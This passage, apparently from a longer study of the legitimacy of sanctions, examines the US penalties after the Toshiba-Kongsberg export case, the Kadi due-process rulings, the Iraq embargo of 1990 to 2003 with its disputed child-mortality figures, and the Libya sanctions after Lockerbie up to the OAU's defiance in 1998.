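| Toshiba Corporation | Majority owner of Toshiba Machine | No penalty, but its chairman and president resigned | Ban on government purchases |
| C. Itoh | Handled the export | Three-month ban on machine-tool exports to the Soviet bloc | None |
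| Wako Koeki | Introduced buyer and seller | Letter of warning | None |
| Kongsberg Trading | Sold the controllers | Closure | Ban on imports and on government purchases |
| Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk | Parent of Kongsberg Trading | Loss of its chief executive and of its Soviet-bloc trade | Ban on government purchases |

The American measures are hard to classify legally. CoCom created no binding obligation for Japan or Norway to breach, so Congress could not easily call its bans countermeasures. Refusing to buy from a company is close to plain retorsion. The import ban is harder to class that way, because the United States had promised Japanese and Norwegian goods access to its market under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Washington would have had to rely on that agreement's exception for national security.

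### Whether the sale made Soviet submarines quieter

Much of the anger in Congress came from the claim that the machines had helped Soviet submarines escape detection. A propeller makes noise when its blades form and burst bubbles and when they cut through the wake of the hull. More precisely machined blades can reduce both kinds of noise. The Soviet navy had a motive to buy the machines because the American spy John Walker had revealed that the US Navy was tracking its submarines by their noise. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987) attributed the timing of the purchase to this disclosure. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would need to spend $25 to $30 billion to recover its advantage.

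The dates fit poorly with the larger claims about how much the sale helped Soviet submarines. Only two of the nine-axis machines were in place by December 1983. The military history website Weapons and Warfare credits the sale for the Victor III, a markedly quieter submarine, but dates its appearance to 1979. The National Interest's *Russia's Victor III* reports that some in the navy called these boats "Walker submarines", after the spy. In June 1985 the head of the US Navy described the Soviet fleet as closing a gap that had been significant ten years earlier, which suggests that the fleet improved over a long period and for several reasons.

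Even the American account of which machines mattered changed. Wrubel reports that by June 1987 officials had come to think the five-axis machines made the submarine propellers and the nine-axis ones made propellers for aircraft carriers. A letter in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Sales and the Soviets* answered the problem of dates by saying that Toshiba had admitted selling the technology as early as 1974. If so, the contracts that Congress punished caused less of the damage.

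The machines probably improved some later propellers, but it is much less certain that they transformed the fleet. Estimates of the harm ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, and the Pentagon, which supplied many of the figures, stood to gain a larger budget for hunting submarines. The false papers were enough to prove the breach, however much harm it did.

### The trade quarrel

The Japanese had good reason to suspect that Congress was retaliating over trade. On 17 April 1987, ten days before the story broke, the United States had put 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese electronics in a dispute over computer chips, and Toshiba was one of the leading chipmakers. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, calls the timing unfortunate for the United States. That summer, members of the House smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. Congress finally passed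 the sanctions as part of the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988, which was aimed largely at opening foreign markets, above all Japan's. Many Japanese called the campaign "Japan-bashing", though their own prime minister had accused Toshiba Machine of betraying the country.

Commercial motives explain the mood in Congress better than the law it passed. Congress also named Kongsberg, which sold almost nothing in the United States and competed with few American firms there. A protectionist law would have kept out Toshiba's televisions, computers and chips. The Senate came close to this in June 1987, when it voted for an amendment by Senator Jake Garn to bar imports from the whole Toshiba group for two to five years. But the final Act barred only the products of Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trading, and Norway had already closed Kongsberg Trading.

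American companies did the most to bring about this retreat. AT&T, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Motorola and Xerox were among those that lobbied against the Garn amendment, because they bought parts and equipment from Toshiba. Apple depended on Toshiba for a printer. The companies warned of billions of dollars in costs and thousands of lost jobs, and Toshiba employed about 4,000 Americans. Garn's text had already allowed exceptions for spare parts, components and existing contracts. The final law kept some exceptions, which the president's order left to the Treasury, the Pentagon and the agencies doing the buying. The U.S. Code's *Title 50, Appendix* records that Congress also barred military stores from stocking Toshiba products until December 1991, but exempted microwave ovens made or assembled in the United States, an exception with no obvious connection to submarine detection.

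So American interests did shape the penalty, mostly by softening it. A better complaint is that enforcement was selective. According to Bown, investigators found that Kongsberg had been working since the early 1970s with toolmakers in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain to sell potentially dangerous equipment to the Soviet Union. Congress named none of those toolmakers in the Act. The text on GovInfo shows that the Act's mandatory penalties for other firms applied only to violations after 23 August 1988, which left older cases to the president's discretion. An outsider who judges by consistency, as Buchanan and Keohane recommend, could accept that Toshiba Machine deserved punishment and still object that European firms had been treated leniently.

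### Why the penalty reached the parent

Toshiba Corporation denied knowing about the sale, and Wrubel found no evidence that it knew. Toshiba's own inquiry, published in September 1987, reached the same conclusion. The inquiry was not independent, since the company had commissioned it, but its report strongly criticized the subsidiary and described burned records and stifled whistle-blowers. The parent company's chairman and president had resigned on 1 July, the day after the Senate vote. In Japan, resignation is the gravest form of apology, and a senior executive may resign over a subordinate's offence without admitting any part in it.

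The main argument for punishing the parent company is deterrence. Estimates at the time put the group's annual sales in the United States at $2 billion to $4 billion, so it had far more to lose there than its toolmaking subsidiary did. A parent company that faces losses of its own will also supervise its subsidiaries more closely. Toshiba set up an export compliance programme that autumn, the first in Japan according to the State Department.

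Wrubel objected that American law does not normally hold an unknowing parent liable for its subsidiary, and saw no reason to treat a foreign parent worse. The president's choice of targets strengthens this objection. The Act required him to punish any other foreign company that had knowingly helped with the sale, but his order named neither C. Itoh nor Wako Koeki, which had brokered it. The parent, which apparently knew nothing, therefore received a heavier American penalty than the brokers.

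Congress changed its approach to punishing a violator's parent company. The 1988 rule for future violations covered any parent, affiliate or subsidiary, but a later law on chemical and biological weapons reached a parent only if it had "knowingly assisted". The second rule is easier to defend to outsiders, but it gives a parent a reason not to ask what its subsidiaries are selling. The same choice would arise over penalties on AI developers that belong to larger corporate groups.

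### The American reply

Defenders of the sanctions answered that Japan and Norway had forfeited the right to handle the matter alone. Japan had about ten officials to review some 200,000 export licences a year, and Norway had six officials in all, while the United States employed 620 people on export control. MITI had earlier allowed a Japanese shipbuilder to sell the Soviet Union a huge floating dock, although Japan's Defence Agency had warned of its military uses. In Norway a two-year limit on prosecutions expired in June 1987, with only one of eight suspects charged. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen in March 1988, roughly $16,000, for its part in sales worth millions. (The year's ban on Soviet-bloc trade cost it far more, over $100 million by one estimate.)

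The Reagan administration accepted most of this but still opposed the sanctions. In a White House statement from the Reagan Library (1987), it said the real problem was weak national controls, which only the allied governments could fix. The Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) add that punishing allied companies would discourage cooperation and invite retaliation against American ones. By then the allies were already strengthening their controls. On 4 September 1987 Japan raised the maximum prison term for export violations from three years to five and the maximum trade ban from one year to three. It also joined the US Navy in research on detecting submarines. Norway was preparing a law with a ten-year limit on prosecutions.

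These reforms came more than a year before the American bans took effect. The threat of sanctions may well have hastened them, and the administration might have achieved little by being patient without an angry Congress behind it. But by December 1988 the bans could no longer bring anyone back into compliance. They punished a past offence, which the law of countermeasures does not allow even against a state. In 1990 Congress took a different approach to missile exports. It ruled out American sanctions on a foreign company while the company's home government is prosecuting it for the same conduct, provided that government follows the international missile-control rules. This rule gives the home state the first chance to act and a reason to do so.

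### What a company or a person can demand

Toshiba Machine was tried in Tokyo, but Congress punished Toshiba Corporation by name in a statute, without a trial. The US Constitution forbids legislatures to convict people without trial, and the drafters of the Garn amendment evidently saw the risk. They made its sections separable, so that the rest would stand if a court struck down the one on Toshiba and Kongsberg.

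The leading case on what such targets can claim concerns a person, the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi. In October 2001 a Security Council committee put him on its list of people associated with al-Qaida and the Taliban. All states had to freeze his assets, and the EU did so by regulation. Nobody showed him the evidence. In 2005 a lower EU court held that it could do almost nothing, because the EU was carrying out a binding Security Council decision.

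In September 2008, in *Kadi and Al Barakaat v Council and Commission*, the EU's Court of Justice disagreed, holding that an EU regulation must respect the fundamental rights in EU law even when it carries out a Security Council resolution. The court didn't claim any power over the Security Council itself. The EU had told Kadi none of the grounds for his listing, so he could not answer them and no court could check them. This violated his rights to be heard and to judicial review, and it made the freeze an unjustified restriction of his property. The court gave the EU three months to correct the fault. It applied the same reasoning to the Al Barakaat International Foundation, a Swedish organisation, so the protection also covers organisations. The EU sent Kadi a summary of reasons and listed him again. In 2013 the court ruled for him a second time, holding that at least one of the stated reasons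 must have a solid enough basis in fact.

The ruling meant that European governments could not obey both their own court and the Council. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests from people and companies to be removed from the al-Qaida list. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, puts the case to the applicant, hears the reply and reports to the committee. Since 2011 a recommendation to remove a name takes effect after 60 days unless every member of the committee agrees to keep the name or one of them refers the matter to the full Council. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012 after such a review.

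The Ombudsperson still has less power than a court and cannot compel a government to hand over secret evidence. The office covers only the sanctions list for al-Qaida and, since 2015, Islamic State. Targets of other UN sanctions have a weaker petition procedure. States cannot use the office either, although Libya made a due-process argument in the 1990s about where two of its citizens should stand trial.

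Kadi's case would have given Toshiba Corporation little help. Kadi had lost the use of property he already owned, but Toshiba lost the chance to sell to a foreign government, which few legal systems treat as a right. A coalition can therefore often punish a company by closing its markets to it without giving reasons or a hearing, though it will probably have to offer both if it wants outsiders to believe the charge.

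## Iraq, 1990 to 2003: universal sanctions that lost support

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and four days later the Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq. *Security Council resolution 661 (1990)* passed by 13 votes to none, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining. The Soviet Union, Iraq's largest arms supplier, and France, another major supplier, both voted for it. Turkey and Saudi Arabia shut the pipelines that carried most of Iraq's oil abroad. The sanctions bound every state and stayed in force for almost thirteen years, but by the end several governments were openly ignoring them and many more wanted them lifted. Despite the valid vote, the sanctions lost legitimacy once outsiders blamed them for mass deaths and could no longer tell what Iraq had to do to end them.

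### An embargo with no end date

A military coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991, which removed the original reason for the embargo. *Resolution 687 (1991)* gave the embargo a new purpose by requiring Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and any material it could use in a nuclear weapon. The Council adopted the resolution on 3 April 1991 by 12 votes to 1, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. A new body of inspectors, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would oversee most of the work, and the International Atomic Energy Agency would handle the nuclear part. The Council asked for a plan that would finish the destruction within 45 days of the plan's approval.

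Security Council Resolution 687 set separate tests for lifting the bans on Iraq's exports and imports. Under paragraph 22, the ban on exports, which were mostly oil, would end once the Council had approved a fund to compensate victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had disarmed. Under paragraph 21, the Council would review every 60 days the ban on selling goods to Iraq, in light of the government's "policies and practices", including its compliance with all relevant resolutions. Those resolutions also covered missing Kuwaitis, stolen property and, on some readings, Iraq's treatment of its own people.

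Neither ban had an expiry date. *Security Council Conflicts Over Sanctions* (Graham-Brown, 1995) describes the result as a "reverse veto", because any one of the five permanent members could keep the embargo in place by disagreeing that Iraq had met the conditions. In 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, pointed to 36 successive reviews in which the Council had maintained the sanctions. Those reviews are weaker evidence of continuing support than they appear, because a review that ended in disagreement also left the sanctions in place.

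### How one country could stop a shipment

A committee of all the Council's members ran the embargo by consensus. A sale went ahead unless a member objected, and any member could place a contract on hold without persuading the others. A post on the discussion list of CASI, a British group that campaigned against the sanctions, noted that only the United States, Britain and, earlier on, France had used this power.

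Holds became much more important after the oil-for-food programme began. Iraq had refused earlier offers of limited oil sales, and in late 1993 it broke off talks on them to press for a complete end to the sanctions. The Council made a new offer in April 1995, Iraq accepted it in May 1996, and oil began to flow that December. Buyers paid into an account that the UN controlled and used to pay for food, medicine and other civilian goods. In *Videotaped Remarks on Expansion of United Nations Security Council Resolution 986* (1998), President Clinton endorsed more than doubling the permitted oil sales. Iraq then had much more money to spend, and the committee had many more contracts to approve.

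By mid-May 2001, contracts worth about $3.7 billion were on hold. UN News' *Iraq* reports that in one week the committee released contracts worth $42 million and held others worth $238 million, including one for diesel locomotives. Members usually said the paperwork lacked technical details or the goods might have military uses. The Government of Iraq's *Letter dated 24 June 2001 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* accused the United States and Britain of stopping humanitarian goods on flimsy pretexts.

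The Americans had reason to fear that Iraq would rearm. In USINFO's *Walker's Remarks on Iraq Before the Senate Armed Services Committee* (2000), a senior American diplomat warned that without sanctions Iraq would spend an estimated $20 billion of that year's oil revenue rebuilding its weapons and forces. Iraq had lied to inspectors for years, and equipment for a power station or water plant can be hard to tell from equipment for a weapons factory. But the procedure let one government make that judgement for everyone, and outsiders could not tell whether a refusal was careful or spiteful. Gordon (2024), a philosopher who has studied the sanctions closely, attributes much of their damage to obscure committee procedures such as these holds.

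### The child-mortality survey

Iraqis undoubtedly suffered, but the number of children who died is disputed. The bombing in 1991 damaged the country's electricity, water and sewage systems, and Iraq, which had imported about 70% of its food, could no longer export the oil that paid for it. *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* cites an Iraqi health ministry analysis which found that health care funding fell by 90% in the 1990s.

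Researchers who conducted a small survey in Baghdad in 1995 suggested that the sanctions had killed 567,000 children. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization sponsored the survey, and the Iraqi government staffed it. One of the researchers later arranged for teams with foreign supervisors to question the same mothers again. Many did not confirm the deaths, and some of the reported deaths turned out to be miscarriages or stillbirths. Few people noticed the correction when it appeared in 1997. By then a television interviewer had asked Albright, who was ambassador to the UN at the time, about half a million dead children. She replied that "we think the price is worth it". She seemed to accept the number, and Iraq later cited her answer in a letter to the Council.

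The figure that most influenced later opinion came from a much larger survey. Between February and May 1999 Unicef, the UN children's agency, collected birth histories from about 24,000 households in central and southern Iraq and 14,000 in the Kurdish north, which Baghdad did not control. Unicef supervised the northern survey directly, while the Iraqi government supplied the interviewers for the rest. In the centre and south, deaths of children under five appeared to have risen from 56 per 1,000 births in 1984–89 to 131 in 1994–99. Unicef's director said that half a million fewer children would have died if mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. Her comparison included the effects of the war as well as the sanctions, but opponents often quoted the number as the sanctions' death toll.

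American and British officials also used the survey to defend the sanctions. They pointed out that child mortality had fallen in the Kurdish north, which was under the same embargo, and blamed Saddam Hussein for the difference. In 2010 Tony Blair cited the survey's death rate to Britain's Iraq Inquiry as evidence of what the invasion had achieved.

The reported rise in child mortality was probably not real. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, compared the 1999 survey with surveys from 2004, 2006 and 2011. All three later surveys put the death rate for 1995–2000 at around 40 per 1,000, and none showed more than a slight rise after 1990. The UN quietly revised its own estimates in 2009. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Saddam Hussein's government rigged the 1999 data, either during the interviews or when staff entered the answers,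 to get the sanctions lifted.

Dyson and Cetorelli call the deception "beyond doubt", which is a little stronger than their evidence supports. They have good grounds for saying that the survey was wrong, but their case for deliberate fraud is indirect. It rests on the size of the discrepancy, the government's control of the interviewers and its obvious motive. The later surveys also have faults. The organisers of the 2004 survey interviewed every household again because they thought mothers had left out so many deaths. A critic on ZNetwork, replying to an earlier version of the argument, objected that few of the later surveys reached back far enough to rule out a jump in deaths in 1990–91. GICJ, which campaigns for Iraqi victims, defends Unicef's original finding in *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*.

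Other estimates of the excess deaths differ widely. The Nation's *A Hard Look at Iraq Sanctions* reports that Richard Garfield, a public-health researcher, thought the most likely number was 227,000 for 1990 to March 1998. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* contrasts an estimate of 380,000 to 480,000 for 1991–98 with one of no more than 68,000 for 1991–96. The highest estimate relied on the 1999 survey. The lowest came from researchers for the UN's oil-for-food inquiry, who were among the first to suspect tampering.

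The perceived legitimacy of a penalty depends on how much harm people believe it does, so a false figure can damage it as much as a true one. Outsiders had good reason to believe this figure, because it came from a respected agency and an independent panel had checked the methods and found no problems. The coalition had spent years inspecting Iraq's weapons but had no count of its own of deaths in the area Baghdad governed, so Iraq's government controlled much of the evidence about the sanctions' effects.

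The sanctions might well have lost support even without the false figure. France and Russia were pressing for relief by 1994, before either disputed survey appeared. Dyson and Cetorelli think people believed the fraud partly because they already considered the sanctions wrong. The figure probably strengthened an objection that the real hardship had already created.

### Whether disarmament would be enough

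American leaders said early on that they wanted more than disarmament. In May 1991, less than two months after Resolution 687, President George H. W. Bush said he did not want to lift the sanctions while Saddam Hussein was in power, although the resolution did not require Iraq to change its leader. MEES's *US and UK Affirm No Easing of UN Sanctions* (1991) reported the same position from the American and British governments.

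In *Policy Speech on Iraq*, Albright (1997) rejected the view that Iraq could earn sanctions relief by meeting its weapons obligations alone. She insisted that Iraq comply with every resolution and prove its peaceful intentions, but added that the evidence was "overwhelming that Saddam Hussein's intentions will never be peaceful". The Government of Iraq replied in *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, which quoted paragraph 22 and accused the United States of using the Council to settle accounts.

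Iraq had the stronger argument about oil. Albright's wider test fits paragraph 21, but paragraph 22 makes the end of the export ban depend on disarmament and the compensation fund. The United States could still block relief in practice, because paragraph 22 required the Council's agreement. France and Russia wanted to reward progress in stages. In July 1998 Russia tried to have the Council declare the nuclear part of disarmament complete, to give Iraq a reason to keep cooperating, but the United States insisted on full compliance.

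The Institute for Public Accuracy, a group critical of American policy, collected official statements on the sanctions in a chronology. In November 1997 Clinton said that Iraq's latest defiance meant the sanctions would last "until the end of time or as long as he lasts". A month later he said Saddam Hussein was wrong to think that the United States would never vote to lift them. In August 1998 the American ambassador to the UN said they might stay "in perpetuity", and in November Albright praised the sanctions' clear road map. The Los Angeles Times article *Albright Says Iraq Deal Satisfies Main U.S. Goals*, on the February 1998 crisis over access to presidential sites, reported that Washington would oppose easing the sanctions even if Iraq kept its new agreement on inspections.

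These statements gave Iraq less reason to disarm and gave outsiders reason to suspect that the coalition's goal had changed. Thompson treats the Council's approval as information about a coalition's aims, but by 1997 outsiders had newer information from the coalition's leader. Voeten's account is also consistent with sanctions losing support after such a change.

Iraq's conduct kept support for the sanctions from collapsing sooner. It admitted the extent of its biological weapons programme only around the time a senior official, Hussein Kamil, defected in 1995. The White House (1997) pointed out that no Council member questioned the need for sanctions in an October 1997 debate, although five abstained on the resolution threatening new travel restrictions. When Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors in August 1998, the Council voted unanimously to suspend the sanctions reviews, a decision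 that Clinton's *Statement on the United Nations Security Council Vote on Iraq* (1998) welcomed. Many governments evidently disliked how the United States was running the sanctions but still thought that Iraq had to cooperate.

### Inspectors and spies

Iraq also claimed that the inspectors worked for American intelligence. Democracy Now!'s *Iraq Bars U.S. Inspectors from Taking Part in UNSCOM* (1997) quotes Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, complaining that the Pentagon or the CIA was the real "end user" of the inspectors' work. This sounded like an excuse because the Iraqi government was hiding documents.

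It was partly true. In January 1999 American newspapers reported, and US officials acknowledged, that American intelligence agents had worked under UNSCOM's cover in an operation that included eavesdropping on Iraqi communications. The disclosure was more damaging because it came a few weeks after the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq for four days over its obstruction of the inspectors. The targets included units that protected Saddam Hussein.

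The eavesdropping had a legitimate use. UNSCOM had no intelligence service and depended on governments to help find what Iraq concealed. The security units that guarded the president were also suspected of hiding weapons records, so listening to them could help both inspectors and anyone planning an air strike. But outsiders could not tell which purpose was the main one. UNSCOM never worked in Iraq again. In December 1999 the Council replaced it with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments. China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained from the vote, and Iraq kept the new inspectors out until November 2002.

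### Oil, debts and kickbacks

The governments that most wanted the sanctions lifted had money at stake. Iraq owed Russia large debts, and Graham-Brown reports that by early 1995 both French and Russian interests were discussing terms for exploring oil fields in southern Iraq. These financial stakes probably made the two governments readier to believe that Iraq had disarmed. They can't fully explain the change of position, since the Soviet Union and France also had valuable business in Iraq when they voted for the embargo in 1990. By the mid-1990s, though, Kuwait was free, the losses had continued for years, and the end of the sanctions seemed to depend on Washington. The United States had interests in the region too, and in her 1997 speech Albright called the security of Gulf oil supplies a vital national interest.

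Oil-for-food let Iraq reward its friends. Iraq could choose who bought its oil, and Russian companies bought almost a third of it. When Iraq priced the oil below the market, buyers could resell it at a profit and pass some of that back. Iraq also collected kickbacks from suppliers of civilian goods, usually by adding false charges for transport or after-sales service. An independent inquiry set up by the UN and led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, published its final report in October 2005. It estimated that Iraq had taken about $1.8 billion in illicit payments through the programme, of which $229 million came from surcharges on oil and the rest from kickbacks on goods. More than 2,200 companies had dealings that involved these payments.

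The consensus rule that let Washington hold up contracts also protected this corruption. At a later U.S. House hearing, a member complained that political and economic agendas often prevailed in the committee because it needed everyone's agreement. But from 2001 the United States and Britain used the rule against the surcharges. They withheld approval of oil prices until after tankers had loaded, so buyers could no longer count on a margin from which to pay Iraq. The surcharges shrank, but some buyers stayed away, which left less money for civilian goods.

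Volcker's inquiry found that smuggling outside the programme had brought Iraq far more, about $11 billion. Much of this trade went through Jordan and Turkey, both American partners, and Washington knew about it and largely tolerated it. Jordan had few other sources of cheap oil. But overlooking its partners' smuggling left the coalition in a weak position to accuse France and Russia of putting trade before disarmament.

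By 2000 some governments were openly defying the sanctions. Russian, French and Arab aircraft flew to Baghdad that autumn, some without the committee's approval, and Syria began importing Iraqi oil through a reopened pipeline. The United States and Britain responded by proposing "smart sanctions", which would free most civilian trade and tighten control of weapons and smuggling. According to the Arms Control Association, the two governments had agreed with China and France by late June 2001 on which goods would still need review. Russia, the remaining permanent member, blocked the plan. Iraq also rejected it and halted its oil sales in protest. MERIP's *Smart Sanctions* (2001) explains that Baghdad could expect the existing sanctions to keep eroding even if it made no concessions on inspections.

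In May 2002 the Council unanimously adopted a narrower system, which all five permanent members sponsored. Civilian goods could now go to Iraq unless they appeared on a list of items with possible military uses. Syria voted in favour, but according to the United Nations summary of his speech, its delegate criticised the committee's record on contracts worth more than $5 billion and the blocking of contracts for political reasons. The change reduced the harm to civilians but did not make it clearer when the embargo would end. The invasion came ten months later, too soon to tell whether narrower sanctions would have won back support.

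### The coalitions of 1990 and 2003

In November 1990 the Council authorised force to free Kuwait by 12 votes to 2, with China abstaining. Egypt and Syria sent troops, and foreign governments paid most of America's costs. In November 2002 the Council voted unanimously to give Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. The United States and Britain then sought a further resolution authorising war, but abandoned the attempt in March 2003 after stiff resistance led by France, Russia and Germany, according to PBS NewsHour's *U.N. Lifts Sanctions on Iraq, Backs Coalition Control* (2003). The United States and Britain argued that Iraq's breaches had revived the authority to use force that the Council gave in 1990, but many international lawyers rejected this argument.

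Turkey shows how much the response of third parties had changed. In 1990 it gave up its income from Iraq's pipeline, but in March 2003 its parliament refused to let American troops invade from Turkish soil, despite the offer of a large aid package. Fresh authorisation might have changed some votes in that parliament, but the two cases also differed in other ways. Iraq's occupation of Kuwait was plain to everyone, while the breach alleged in 2003 was hidden. The coalition's aim had changed from restoring Kuwait's government to removing Iraq's. War also demands more of outsiders than sanctions do. France and Germany opposed the invasion partly because they wanted to give the inspectors, who had returned in November 2002, more time.

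The later search for weapons supported the doubters on the main factual question. The American-led Iraq Survey Group reported in 2004 that Iraq had no militarily significant stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had abandoned its biological programme by the mid-1990s. Searchers did find old chemical shells from before 1991, and the group concluded that Saddam Hussein had hoped to rebuild his weapons programmes once the sanctions ended. Years before the invasion, then, Iraq had carried out most of the disarmament that paragraph 22 required, but it had destroyed weapons in secret and lied about them, which made its compliance very hard to verify. The Council lifted the trade sanctions on 22 May 2003 without having agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

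## Libya, 1992 to 2003: African states stop complying

While the embargo on Iraq was in force, the Security Council imposed much lighter sanctions on Libya for refusing to hand over two men. On 21 December 1988 a bomb had destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing 270 people. In September 1989 another bomb killed 171 people on a French airliner over Niger. In November 1991 the United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents with the Lockerbie bombing. They demanded that Libya surrender both men for trial in an American or Scottish court, disclose all it knew, accept responsibility for its officials' actions and pay compensation. France joined them in demanding that Libya give up terrorism.

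The coalition asked the Council to endorse its demands without accusing Libya of breaking a treaty, and Libya then defied the Council. Libya itself appealed to a treaty. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity (OAU), which included nearly every African state, decided that its members would stop enforcing the sanctions.

### Three votes

| Resolution | Votes for and against | Abstaining | Main effect |
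|---|---|---|---|
| 731, 21 January 1992 | 15–0 | None | Urged Libya to meet the demands |
| 748, 31 March 1992 | 10–0 | Cape Verde, China, India, Morocco, Zimbabwe | Banned flights to and from Libya and arms sales; cut the staff of Libyan embassies |
| 883, 11 November 1993 | 11–0 | China, Djibouti, Morocco, Pakistan | Froze some Libyan funds abroad; banned sales of some oil equipment |

*The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism* (Hurd 2005) reports that the sponsors of *Security Council resolution 731 (1992)* agreed on the proposal in December 1991 but waited until January, when Cuba and Yemen left the Council, to secure a unanimous vote. The American delegate then cited the vote as proof that the international community had spoken. Ten weeks later, all three African members abstained on *Security Council resolution 748 (1992)*, which passed with ten votes, one more than it needed.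 Cape Verde voted for *Security Council resolution 883 (1993)* the following year, but Morocco abstained again.

The Council did not ban Libya's oil sales, although crude oil brought in 85% of its export earnings in 1991. Italy bought about a quarter of its imported oil from Libya, and Spain, Germany and France were also large customers. So the coalition exempted Libya's most important export because it was also important to Europe. Critics could fairly call this self-interested, though it also spared Libyans the kind of hardship that Iraqis suffered.

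### The Montreal Convention and the World Court

The 1971 Montreal Convention covers attacks on civil aircraft, and Libya, the United States and Britain had all ratified it. A state that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors, and it may choose which. Disputes over what the treaty requires go to arbitration and, if that fails, to the International Court of Justice. Libya claimed that it had met its obligations by investigating the two suspects itself, and that the coalition was evading the treaty by going to the Security Council.

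The treaty let a state either extradite suspects or prosecute them itself, so Libya had a respectable case on the text alone. But the suspects worked for the Libyan state, and the coalition could reasonably reply that this choice made little sense when the government investigating the bombing may have ordered it.

Libya took both governments to the Court in March 1992 and asked for an interim order to stop them from coercing it. The Council adopted the flight ban three days after the hearings ended. On 14 April, the day before the ban took effect, the Court refused Libya's request. It reasoned that UN members must carry out the Council's decisions and that their duties under the Charter override their other treaties, which at that stage appeared to include the Montreal Convention.

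On 27 February 1998 the Court rejected American and British objections and held that a dispute under the Convention existed and that it could hear the case, which Libya had filed before the Council imposed sanctions. The Court never decided whether the sanctions were lawful or whether Libya could keep the suspects, because the parties jointly withdrew the case in 2003.

### Legitimacy as a resource for the weaker side

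Hurd's article on Libya explains how a weak state can use other governments' belief in the Council's authority against stronger states.

The coalition had defended its sanctions with three arguments. It said that terrorism threatened international peace and was therefore the Council's responsibility. It said that the measures followed due process, since they were limited and proportionate and allowed humanitarian exceptions. And it said that no state should be free to ignore the Council, whatever the merits of the original dispute. The last argument could persuade governments that doubted the evidence but saw themselves as law-abiding.

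Libya accepted these principles but argued that the coalition was violating them. It said the Council had punished it before any court had heard the case, and that the coalition's demands for Libyan documents and witnesses suggested its investigators had not yet seen all the evidence. Libya also claimed to respect international organisations, since it had offered to deliver the suspects to the UN Development Programme's office in Tripoli, the UN secretary-general or the World Court. This offer let it present its quarrel as one with only Washington and London. Libya's least convincing argument was that the sanctions were the real threat to peace because they lacked wide support.

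Libya also kept proposing other places for the trial. Jentleson and Whytock's *Who "Won" Libya?* dates Libya's first offer of a trial in a neutral country to March 1992. In December 1994 Libya bought full-page newspaper advertisements proposing that a Scottish court try the men at The Hague. The coalition called the idea a "nonstarter".

Hurd points out that anybody can appeal to a principle such as due process, whereas using a symbol that the Council controls, such as the blue helmets of UN peacekeepers, requires its permission. If a coalition justifies its sanctions by such a principle, the target can hold the coalition to that principle, and the coalition can't dismiss the target's complaint without seeming to abandon it. Hurd argues that this is why the United States and Britain defended themselves at the World Court and risked losing there. He adds to Claude's account of UN approval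 that governments keep arguing about what the approval means after the Council gives it.

None of this required Libya to be sincere. Jentleson and Whytock report that in July 1995, seven months after the advertisements, Libya decided to revive its secret nuclear programme despite having ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It concealed its own smuggling while publicising other countries' breaches of the flight ban. It even announced that a July 1998 visit by Egypt's president was a breach, although the Council had approved the visit in advance.

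### The decision at Ouagadougou

African governments had objected to the sanctions for years before they defied them. The OAU summit of June 1993 asked the Council to lift them, as MEES's *OAU Summit Calls For Lifting Of Sanctions Against Libya* (1993) reports. OAU ministers repeated the appeal in a resolution of June 1995, and an OAU resolution of February 1996 praised Libya's flexibility. In September 1997 Robert Mugabe, Zimbabwe's president and then OAU chairman, urged the Council to consider a trial by the World Court, according to IPS's *Africa Urges Compromise in Libyan Sanctions Row* (1997). Meanwhile, a few aircraft broke the ban each year, starting in 1995 with Libyan flights that took pilgrims to Mecca.

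The OAU's heads of state met in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, from 8 to 10 June 1998. Libya's UN ambassador forwarded the text of their decision to the Council in *Letter dated 10 June 1998 from the Permanent Representative* (Dorda, 1998). The decision covered all the sanctions in both resolutions, though accounts of it usually mention only the flight ban. Members would stop complying in September if the United States and Britain had not accepted a trial in a neutral country by July, when the next review was due. They would stop immediately for religious duties, humanitarian emergencies and OAU business.

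The heads of state gave legal reasons, some of them weak. They welcomed the World Court's February judgment as if it called for a neutral trial, but it had only established that the Court could hear the case. They cited the Charter's provisions favoring peaceful settlement of disputes and referral of legal ones to the Court. They also cited Article 27(3), which requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on it. This bore directly on the charge of self-interest, because the coalition's members had voted on their own dispute. Without the votes of the United States, Britain and France, both sanctions resolutions would have failed. But Article 27(3) covers the Council's recommendations for peaceful settlement, and the sanctions were binding measures under a different chapter of the Charter. The objection therefore had more force against Resolution 731, which imposed nothing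 and would have passed without the three votes.

The OAU had no power to release its members from a binding Council decision, so its defiance of the sanctions was probably unlawful. The sanctions were probably as lawful in June 1998 as in 1992, but African governments no longer accepted them. These governments still claimed to be following the Charter, which fits Hurd's view that Libya had given them a respectable reason to disobey.

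President Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso flew to Tripoli on 20 July, apparently without permission. MEES's *Libya Urges Arabs To Defy Embargo* (1998) lists him among three African leaders who broke the ban that month, before the September date. Compaoré had just become OAU chairman, so he may have considered the trip OAU business.

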